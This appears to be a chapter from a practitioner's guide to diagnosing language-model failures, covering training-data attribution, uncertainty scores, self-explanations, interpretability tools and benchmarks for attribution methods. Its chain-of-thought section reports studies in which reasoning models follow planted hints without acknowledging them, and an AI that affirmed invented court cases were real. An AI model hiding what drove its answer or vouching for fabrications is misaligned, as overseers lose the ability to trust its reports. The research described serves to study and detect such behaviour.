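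Errudite's users need a hypothesis before they can write a query. *iSEA* (2022) instead searches automatically for groups of inputs with high error rates. A search through many possible groups will find some that look bad by chance, so the team should confirm a suspicious group on new data.

None of these techniques shows what happened inside the model. They could show that the summariser omits people who appear late, but not whether information about Lindt was lost while the model processed the report, or whether the model represented her role correctly and still selected other material when writing. They also don't show where this tendency came from.

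### Tracing a failure to the training data

Training-data attribution looks for the examples that taught a model to behave as it does. The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and see how the output's probability changes. With a million examples, that means training a million models. An influence function estimates the result from the model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

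I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ, z),

where *z* is the training example, z′ is the output to explain and θ stands for the model's weights. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text a low probability. The last factor, the gradient of the loss on *z*, shows how that example pulled on the weights during training. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the loss of that pull into an estimated shift in the weights, and the first factor converts the shift into a change in the loss on z′. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated change from removing *z*. A positive value means that the output would become less likely without that example.

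For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, which it predicts for every input, and its loss is half the squared error. Its 100 training values average 3, so training sets θ to 3. We want to estimate how removing a training value of 6 would change the loss on a new value of 5. The gradient of the loss is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training value and 3 − 5 = −2 for the new value. H is 1, so the influence is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, and the estimated increase in loss is 6/100 = 0.06. Retraining without the 6 increases the loss by 0.061.

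The Hessian, H, is the main obstacle to using this method on a language model, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10 quadrillion entries, a matrix too large to compute or invert. The method also requires a gradient for every training example it scores.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations, all of which use compressed gradients. GradSim ignores curvature and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among the gradients. K-FAC breaks the Hessian into smaller matrices for the model's linear layers. TrackStar and K-FAC need an extra pass over the training data. Even an exact calculation would rest on assumptions that neural networks usually violate, such as the assumption that training has reached a minimum of the loss.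 It would also tend to miss the combined effect of several examples. If ten training examples repeat the same false claim, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the ten together caused the error.

To check whether the scores identify the right examples, the researchers chose grammatical properties, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, that they could filter out of the training data. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained the property. If only the first model learned the property, a good method should rank the removed sentences highly. On average, the highly ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. The results also varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. The largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens,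 and the methods scored a sample of about five million sentences, so the conditions were more favourable than they would be with a commercial model.

Results on larger models are mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one study in which BM25, a standard keyword search, found texts that state a given fact more reliably than TrackStar did. In another, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, such texts appeared among the 500 most influential documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. The scores could still be right, because a model may learn a fact from texts that only hint at it. Retraining can settle the matter, but the checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

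Software is becoming less of an obstacle to training data attribution. Sindlinger and colleagues used Bergson, an open-source library, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents another designed for large language models. The choice of method still matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

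Training-data attribution is the right tool when a team has the training data, suspects that some of it is faulty and is able to retrain the model. Suppose the team fine-tuned its summariser on 5,000 reports with human-written summaries, and the model now keeps adding that a regulator is investigating, which the reports don't mention. Influence scores might lead the team to a batch of summaries whose writers had added this from their own knowledge. The team could then delete the batch, retrain the model and check whether it still adds the claim. Influence scores are more useful when the wording varies across the batch, because a text search would find a repeated phrase much faster.

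They are less suitable for the Lindt omission. If nearly all 5,000 human summaries ignore the final third of the report, no example stands out and removing any one makes no difference. Counting how many summaries use that final third would reveal the fault at once. The team can't use either method on a closed commercial model, because it doesn't have the original training data.

### Uncertainty from probabilities and repeated answers

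An uncertainty score estimates how unsure a model was of its output. It can help a practitioner decide which of several thousand outputs to examine first, but it doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty.

The simplest scores use token probabilities. Multiplying them penalises long texts, so people often average their logarithms instead. Perplexity, a common version of this average, is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pₜ),

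where pₜ is the probability of token *t* and *n* is the number of tokens. It equals 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and rises as the probabilities fall. Averages can hide the token that matters. If a 20-token sentence contains a name with a probability of 0.01 and 19 other tokens at 0.95, its perplexity is 1.32. A sentence whose tokens all have a probability of 0.76 has the same perplexity. To find invented names, a practitioner should look at the lowest probabilities, or at those of the names themselves.

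Token probabilities can also be low because synonyms compete with each other, a problem that semantic entropy avoids by comparing meanings. The practitioner asks the same question several times with random sampling switched on and groups the replies that mean the same thing. Often a second model does the grouping by checking whether each reply implies the other. The score is

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

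where p(c) is the share of replies in group *c*.

Suppose the practitioner asks ten times who signed the false accounts. Four replies are "Maria Lindt", three are "the auditor, Lindt", one is "Ms Lindt did" and two are "the chair". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28. Grouping the replies by meaning gives eight for Lindt and two for the chair. The entropy falls to 0.50, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing. If the replies had split evenly between Lindt and the chair, the semantic entropy would be 0.69, the highest possible for two answers.

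Practitioners can also use repeated sampling to investigate an omission, which they can't do directly with token probabilities because the missing words have none. If four of ten summaries mention Lindt, the model often comes close to including her, and a small change to the prompt might be enough. If none does, the omission is probably more systematic. But ten is a small sample, and a model that mentions her in 10 per cent of its summaries would leave her out of all ten about a third of the time.

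These scores cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If all ten replies blame the chair, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten correctly named Lindt. The model can easily repeat the same wrong answer when the training data repeats a false claim or when the application has trimmed the paragraph that names her. Token probabilities have the same weakness. High confidence also doesn't show that a prediction is stable. The duplicate-question classifier was 98.2 per cent confident, but it changed its answer when one word changed. A team that reviews only uncertain outputs will therefore miss the errors its model makes most consistently, and should also check a random sample of the confident outputs.

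Some hosted services don't return token probabilities, so practitioners may need to check the documentation for the exact model. Semantic entropy works without token probabilities, but generating ten replies per question costs about ten times as much as generating one, plus the cost of comparing them.

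## Can practitioners rely on a model's own explanation or on its internals?

A practitioner who wants to know why the summariser left out Lindt can ask it, which takes one more request and needs only text access. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) say written reasons are appealing because people need specialist knowledge to interpret SHAP values or heat maps, but not to read a sentence. A written reason can also express a joint cause, which a score for one paragraph can't. For example, it can explain that the model dropped Lindt because she appears late and the summary had only three sentences.

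Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its output are not explanations. When someone asks for a reason, the model runs again and predicts another series of tokens. A real explanation of the first output would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data that produced it, and Sarkar holds that the model has no access to these when it writes the reason. In his view, asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt doesn't help, because the reason is still predicted text. He cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real. It answered that they were, and that legal databases contained them.

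The argument is strongest when the reason is requested in a new conversation, where the model, like any other reader, has only the report and the summary. It is weaker within the same conversation, because a transformer's later tokens can draw, through attention, on intermediate results from earlier ones. Some information about the first computation is therefore still available, but only experiments can show whether the model uses it. The argument also applies less to a chain of thought that comes before the answer, since that text becomes part of the input and can affect the answer.

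### Planting a cue

One way to test a model's stated reason, used by Turpin and colleagues, is to plant a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, with 41,832 runs in total.

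When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In that study, chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so practitioners shouldn't take length as a sign that the reasoning is faithful.

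The percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search counted 74.4 per cent as faithful. Adding language-model judges raised this to 82.6 per cent, while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet, gave 69.7 per cent because it required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning. For one model, the rates differed by 30.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues used a different judge, so the higher rates in the newer study are not evidence that models have become more faithful.

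Which text the practitioner reads also matters. Reasoning models produce a "thinking" text and a visible answer, and Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. In 11.8 per cent, neither text acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* interprets a similar gap as suppression, but answers also leave out a good deal simply because they are usually much shorter than the thinking behind them. Whatever the cause, practitioners should log the thinking text if the service provides it.

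A team could try the same test on its summariser by adding a false note that the editor blames the chair, then checking whether the summaries change and whether the reasoning mentions the note. A good result would apply only to that kind of cue. A model that reliably mentions planted notes may still fail to mention a habit that isn't written in the prompt, such as a preference for opening paragraphs.

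Newer models also follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

### Editing the reasoning

Other tests change the reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, and check whether the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses five such tests and one that compares attribution scores instead.

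| Test | What the researcher does | Expected result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning off before it reaches the answer | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Adding a mistake | Puts an error in one step and has the model write the rest again | The original answer becomes less likely |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The original answer becomes less likely |
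| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and has the model write the rest again | The original answer stays as likely |
| CC-SHAP | Calculates Shapley values for the answer and for the reasoning | The same input tokens matter to both |
| Unlearning | Alters the weights to remove the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |

Suppose the model's score for its chosen answer falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when a researcher cuts the reasoning short. The early-answering score is the difference, 0.50, which suggests that the answer depended on the missing steps. If the model's score falls only to 0.78, the difference is 0.02, and the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. The question may also be so easy that the model could answer it without reasoning.

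Since nobody can observe a model's true reasoning, Sun and colleagues check whether the tests agree with each other. Their framework, FaithMATE, generates several chains of thought for each question and scores them with one test. It then trains the model towards the highest-scoring ones and applies the other tests to the trained model. If all the tests measured the same property, training on one should raise scores on the others.

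The researchers tried this on three models with four to eight billion weights, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. Among the first four tests in the table, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons for science and 51 of 72 for logic. If the tests had nothing in common, about half the scores might have risen by chance, so these tests overlap only partly. When the researchers trained a Llama model on the added-mistakes test, its score nearly doubled, from 0.097 to 0.191. Its early-answering score barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119, and its paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.038.

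Training on the unlearning test carried over more reliably, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons. But the average gain across all the tests in the study was small, at 0.013 with one training method and 0.020 with the other. Sun and colleagues left out planted cues because the results depend so much on the judge. They conclude that faithfulness is not a single property, and they don't claim to have shown that any of the tests is valid. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" unless they know which test was used.

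These tests are also hard to use on a summariser because they measure how the probabilities of a fixed set of answers change. The practitioner must also be able to make the model continue from edited reasoning, and the unlearning test requires access to the model's weights as well.

### Treating the reason as a hypothesis

LIME, which Sarkar counts as a true explanation, doesn't look inside the model either. Its credibility comes from testing how the model responds to altered inputs, and a practitioner can test a model's stated reasons in the same way. Sarkar accepts that these reasons can help people think critically about an output, as long as nobody presents them as accounts of how the model works.

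Mayne and colleagues measured how much these statements reveal about a model's behaviour. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

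NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The second case in each pair was a real record or a realistic scenario.

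An explanation might help only because it offers sensible reasons that any capable model would give. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that gave the same answer. The table shows average NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
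| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |

A model's own explanation has a consistent advantage, which is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a model can't report anything about its own processing. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model, so a practitioner who asks a second model why the summariser failed may get ideas that are nearly as good.

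About 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on which model gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. Every task in the study had two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem.

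A practitioner can also ask a model for an explanation that is easy to test, such as an edit that would change its output. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it to reverse their verdict, and classify the edited version. On film reviews, the edits succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time for a Llama model with one billion weights and 89.3 per cent for one with 70 billion. Across the whole study, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

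Reversing a verdict with an edit doesn't prove that a model knows its own reasons. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse the verdict of almost any sentiment classifier, so a large model could succeed because it knows how people write about films. The wording of the request can also make an explanation look better than it is. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first list the words that decided the verdict, the edits usually matched human judgements of the evidence more closely, but on the whole they reversed fewer verdicts.

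The practitioner could ask the summariser what change to the report would have made it name Lindt in the summary. If it suggests giving her a more senior title, they can make that edit, generate ten summaries of each version and count how many mention her. If the count doesn't change, they can drop the idea after about 20 requests. This test works whether the suggestion came from self-knowledge or a guess.

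Having a language model do the whole analysis is less promising. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain a classifier that judges whether medical studies are rigorous. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, observed how the classifier's prediction changed, and gave each token an importance score. It did worse than established methods on a measure of how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked tokens are masked, scoring at most 0.029, against 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for Integrated Gradients. It was also more expensive to run. A current model might do better than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the study, but practitioners can already calculate importance scores with established software.

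### Looking inside the model

Internal analysis could answer a question that edits and stated reasons leave open: whether the information about Lindt was lost on the way through the model, or whether it was available and the model wrote about something else. The evidence is in the activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from an activation vector *h*. A common form is

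P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

To use a probe on the summariser, the practitioner could collect 2,000 reports, half of which say that the auditor signed false accounts. They would save the model's activations at the start of its third summary sentence and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They would then test it on new reports whose summaries leave the auditor out. If the probe still works, the information was present at that point, and the fault probably lies in how the model selects content for the summary. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be in a form that such a simple classifier can't detect.

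Even a successful probe shows only that the model's internals contained the information, not that the model used it. The probe may also have learned another difference between the two groups of reports, such as the presence of the word "fraud". Practitioners can reduce that risk by matching the groups closely, for instance with pairs of reports that differ only in the signer's job.

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without being told what they are. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a long list of features:

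h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each *d* is a direction in the space of activations, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the *f* values, so most *f* values end up at or near zero. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The practitioner could compare the features active in successful and failed summaries, and might find one for "company leadership" that is much stronger in the failures. Weakening that feature and generating the summaries again would test whether it affects the failures. However, the names are guesses, and the rebuilt vector always loses some of the information in the original.

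Circuit tracing connects such features into a graph that runs from the input tokens through the layers to an output. In principle, it could show where the path from paragraph eleven stops. But like attribution, it has difficulty with omissions because it needs an output to trace. The practitioner would have to choose a point where the model could have written "auditor" and trace the score for that word.

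All three methods need the model's weights and code that can record activations. A probe also needs labelled examples, but someone who can train a logistic regression can build one. The other two need a set of features trained for the exact model, a graphics processor, and enough experience to recognise a misleading label. They also have to offer more than a good guess, because in the four published debugging cases described earlier, a language model could guess the cause that an interpretability tool had found. Internal analysis is more useful for deciding between causes the practitioner already suspects than for suggesting new ones.

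### Translating the analysis into plain language

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, try to reduce the skill required. Their web application, ELIA, has three pages for analysing OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. The first shows attribution heat maps, the second compares the model's activations for a prompt with its average activations for known kinds of task, such as translation, and the third traces circuits. On each page, another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the charts in plain language.

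For the prompt "The capital of France is", ELIA's circuit page shows features for grammar and country-related terms in the early layers and features for geographical knowledge in the late ones. Removing the features and paths that ELIA identified changed the probability of the output much more than removing random ones. This is good evidence that the circuits affect the model's output, though it doesn't show that their labels are right.

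The plain-language descriptions are also generated text, so ELIA checks them. It splits each description into claims and compares them with the data behind the chart. In the researchers' evaluation, 181 of 204 claims about attribution passed, as did 297 of 308 about circuits. The check is weaker for general claims, which the model that wrote the description also judges. In one example, the model accepted a claim about early layers partly because it matched "a well-established general principle". A claim could pass on those grounds even if the principle didn't hold for that prompt.

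Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience with language models. Each student spent about an hour with the three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95 per cent right on average, intermediate users 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent. The correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), which the researchers take as a sign that ELIA reduced the barriers to understanding.

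The results only weakly support that conclusion. The novices averaged less than half an error each on nine questions, so the questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference. A sample of 18 could also miss a real correlation. The paper reports no comparison group that saw the charts without the descriptions, so the descriptions may have contributed nothing to the scores. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context.

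The students' opinions of the pages are more informative. They rated the attribution page significantly lower than the other two, and its heat map got the lowest score in the study for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5. They preferred charts they could explore, but the main circuit graph overwhelmed some of them. No task involved finding a fault in a model, so the study can't show whether ELIA would help a practitioner find one.

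## On which datasets are the methods compared, and which do best?

No explanation method does best on every dataset. The best method depends on the model, the length of the text and what the researchers count as a correct explanation. In some datasets, people have marked the words that they think justify an answer, and a method scores well if it highlights the same words. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung et al., 2020) combines seven such datasets. One is e-SNLI, where people marked the words that show whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

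Other researchers design experiments in which they know what produced the model's output. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) plants artificial tokens that determine a classifier's label. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gives language models passages that contradict what they learned in training, so that researchers can tell from each answer whether the model used the passage or its training.

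| Data | Task | Size | What counts as the right explanation | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | Classification and question answering | Seven existing datasets | Passages that people marked as evidence | The explanation resembles human reasoning |
| e-SNLI | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 569,033 sentence pairs | Words that people marked | The same |
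| SpanEx | The same task, and checking claims against evidence | 7,071 examples | Pairs of words or phrases that people linked | The explanation links the parts that people link |
| Planted shortcuts | Labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and comments as toxic or not | Three datasets, each 20% larger after the planting | The planted tokens | The method finds words that are known to decide the label |
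| Context use | Answering short factual questions from passages | 63,323 cases per scenario, of which the study used at most 4,802 | The passage and the word that supplied the answer | The method finds the known source of a short answer |

### Human reasons and known causes

Agreement with human reasons measures plausibility, because people mark the words that explain the right answer, not the model's behaviour. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". If people had marked "dull" and "badly acted" in such a review, a method that correctly highlighted the rating would score lower than one that highlighted "dull" and hid the model's reliance on the rating.

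A low score can therefore mean either that the method is poor or that it accurately describes a model that relies on the wrong words, which is what someone diagnosing a failure hopes to find. A planted shortcut removes this ambiguity because the researchers know which tokens the model used. However, a method that finds an artificial token may not find subtler causes.

### Removing the highlighted words

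ERASER also popularised two measures that need no marked answers. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability when the tester removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those words. Suppose a classifier gives a company report a probability of 0.90 for "accounting fraud", and an explanation highlights "signed false accounts". The probability is 0.30 without those words and 0.85 with nothing else:

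- comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
- sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good signs here, but an explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. If the report also mentions that Lindt "falsified the books", removing the first phrase might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then fall to 0.02 while sufficiency stayed at 0.05, because the highlighted words are enough for the prediction but aren't the only evidence for it.

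Researchers usually repeat the calculation for several numbers of top words and average the results, but the details vary. Some count how often the predicted label changes, so they ignore a fall from 0.90 to 0.55 if "accounting fraud" is still the most likely label. Some also reverse the scale for sufficiency so that higher is better. Readers need to check the definition before they compare two papers.

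The main objection, which also applies to deletion scores, is that the altered text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A classifier trained on full reports has probably never labelled the three words "signed false accounts". A change in its output may reflect the missing evidence, the strange input or both. Testers can estimate the effect of the strange input by removing the same number of random words. If that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, about 0.10 of the 0.60 drop may be due to the damage alone. This only partly solves the problem, because removing a verb may do more damage than removing a random word.

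Another remedy is to remove the top-ranked features from the data and retrain the model, so that it is trained on inputs with missing features. But this requires access to the training process, and the tester then studies a different model from the one that failed.

Comprehensiveness may also favour deletion methods, because both remove words and measure how the model's output changes. This may partly explain why studies report that deletion methods are among the most faithful.

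### Finding planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues used a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and two sets of film reviews, one with about 20 tokens per review and the other with about ten times as many. They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one special token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

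The researchers then checked that the models had learned the planted shortcuts by testing them on texts where only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

The score is precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. For a two-token shortcut, a method that ranks only one of the tokens in its top two scores 0.5. The table shows each method's average score over the paper's nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, using the method's best setting. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

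| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Gradient length was the best method on BERT and the worst on the LSTM, while Integrated Gradients was third on BERT and first on the LSTM. LIME was second on both, so it is the safest of the four for someone who doesn't know which method suits their classifier.

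Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method, so a team could easily reject a good method because of a default setting. The software has to reduce the numbers in a token's gradient to a single score, and it can use their length or their average. For the numbers 3 and −4, the length is 5 and the average is −0.5. On BERT, precision was 0.98 with the length and 0.42 with the average. Integrated Gradients scored 0.65 on BERT with a mask token as its baseline but 0.36 with a padding token, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long.

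Methods that found the simplest shortcut also did not reliably find the harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long reviews when the token mattered only if another was present. Each result comes from one trained model, so small differences may be due to chance. The study also left out SHAP, the method that practitioners name most often.

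### Highlighting words, pairs or phrases

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared highlights on single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, the three forms in the earlier Rodney King example. They used sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset e-SNLI is built on, and claims with evidence from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They produced each form with Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, for both BERT and BART, a model of similar size, which gave 12 comparisons across the two datasets. They allowed each form the same number of words to keep the comparisons fair.

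Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs never did, probably because a phrase includes neighbouring words that the model doesn't need. But phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons, perhaps because models handle whole phrases better than scattered words. In nine comparisons, phrase pairs were also the most helpful to a second model trained to predict the first model's answers, and they raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points.

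In 10 of the 12 comparisons, single-word highlights agreed with human marks less than randomly chosen words did. Random words scored as high as 76 per cent on SNLI, probably because people had marked much of these short texts. An agreement score therefore means little without a random baseline.

Integrated Gradients scored worst on comprehensiveness overall. When the highlights were single words, attention scored best for BERT and Shapley values scored best for BART. Shapley values did relatively well on comprehensiveness, but their word and phrase pairs generally matched the human links less well than those from the other techniques. A team that chose a method for its agreement with people could therefore end up with a less faithful one.

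### Finding the context that a model used

The context study by Sun and colleagues is closer to generated text because it tests text generators. One question asks where Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters. Without a passage, a model answers "Newport". The study then adds a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", the answer must come from the passage, so a good explanation should highlight that passage.

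The study has four scenarios: one contradictory passage, one irrelevant passage that mentions a distracting answer, two passages that contradict the model in different ways, and one irrelevant passage followed by a contradictory one. The researchers also swapped the order of the paired passages. They tested five open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters each.

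The paper compares deletion, Integrated Gradients, attention and its own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, and uses that head's attention weights as the highlights.

The table's first two columns show how much the top five highlights reduce uncertainty about the source. A 20 per cent reduction is roughly like going from a coin toss to being right 76 per cent of the time. The other two columns show how highly each method ranks the answer word. A method scores 1 if it ranks the word first every time, and second place scores 0.5.

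| Method | Passage or memory? | Which of two passages? | Answer word, one passage | Answer word, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Deletion | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | Highly variable |
| Integrated Gradients | About 9% | Lower than deletion | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | About 9% | Lower than deletion | 0.147 | 0.162 |

MechLight did best overall. Deletion did slightly better on the first question when the passage contradicted the model, but its results varied widely between models and datasets, and MechLight did better than Deletion when the passage was irrelevant. The paper warns that its estimates of uncertainty are prone to overfitting, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the percentages. A second measure that penalises overfitting showed similar trends.

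Two features of the design may have affected the ranking. MechLight receives the rival answer and the other methods don't, so some of its advantage may come from contrasting the two answers and not from its use of attention heads. Integrated Gradients ran with only ten steps and a padding baseline. Its inventors usually needed at least 20 steps, and the padding baseline did badly on BERT in the shortcut study. The paper concludes that gradient-based methods provide little value for understanding context use, but it tested only this version, which still came second at finding the answer word.

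All four methods did worse on long passages. On ConflictQA, where passages average about 600 tokens, they often failed to rank the answer word in the top ten. In 200 examined cases where the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer word was missing from the top five, the highlights often fell on punctuation and common words, on names near the answer, or on question words such as "who".

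The methods also favoured certain positions. With two long passages, attention and MechLight tended to favour the first, while deletion and Integrated Gradients tended to favour the second, which was nearer the question. The pattern remained when the researchers swapped the passages. The cause could be the models, the methods or both.

If the heat map for the Lindt summary is dark over the report's opening, this bias is another reason to check the map by moving the opening paragraph to the end. If the summary still draws on that paragraph but the highlights stay at the top of the report, the map is misleading.

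The study's ranking of the methods also depends on the test. The researchers measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for two of the models on two of the datasets, with one contradictory passage and with two. MechLight most often identified the known source passage, but it came third or last of the four methods on comprehensiveness in all eight comparisons. On sufficiency, it came first in four and last in two. Attention had the highest comprehensiveness on Qwen when there was one contradictory passage, but the lowest on Pythia.

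### When methods disagree

Practitioners rarely have a known cause to check explanations against, so they often compare methods with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

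Of the 25 interviewees, 21 said that two methods disagree when they give different top features. Nineteen mentioned a difference in direction, where a feature supports the prediction according to one method and opposes it according to the other. Eighteen mentioned a difference in the order of the top features. Almost nobody compared the scores, because 24 considered scores from different methods incomparable.

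The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. They used two tables of personal data, one on criminal defendants and one on loan applicants, a set of news sentences and a set of images. Only the news sentences are text, and an LSTM classified them by topic. The paper describes six kinds of model, although its abstract mentions eight.

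For each news sentence, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared at the same rank in both lists. Plain gradients and gradient times input were one of the closest pairs, sharing 61 per cent of their top words, compared with about 25 per cent for two random lists. LIME's rankings correlated with those of the other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's at 0.2 to 0.4. Agreement doesn't show that a method is right, since two gradient methods can make the same error.

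The methods may disagree less when they score larger units. On images, where LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions, their rankings correlated at 0.90. Scoring sentences or paragraphs might also increase agreement, but the study didn't test that.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 12 from industry and 13 from universities, what they would do about conflicting explanations. Each saw five pairs of charts explaining predictions about criminal defendants, which were based on seven features. In 68 per cent of their answers, participants said the two charts mostly or completely disagreed. They then chose which explanation to rely on, or answered that it depended.

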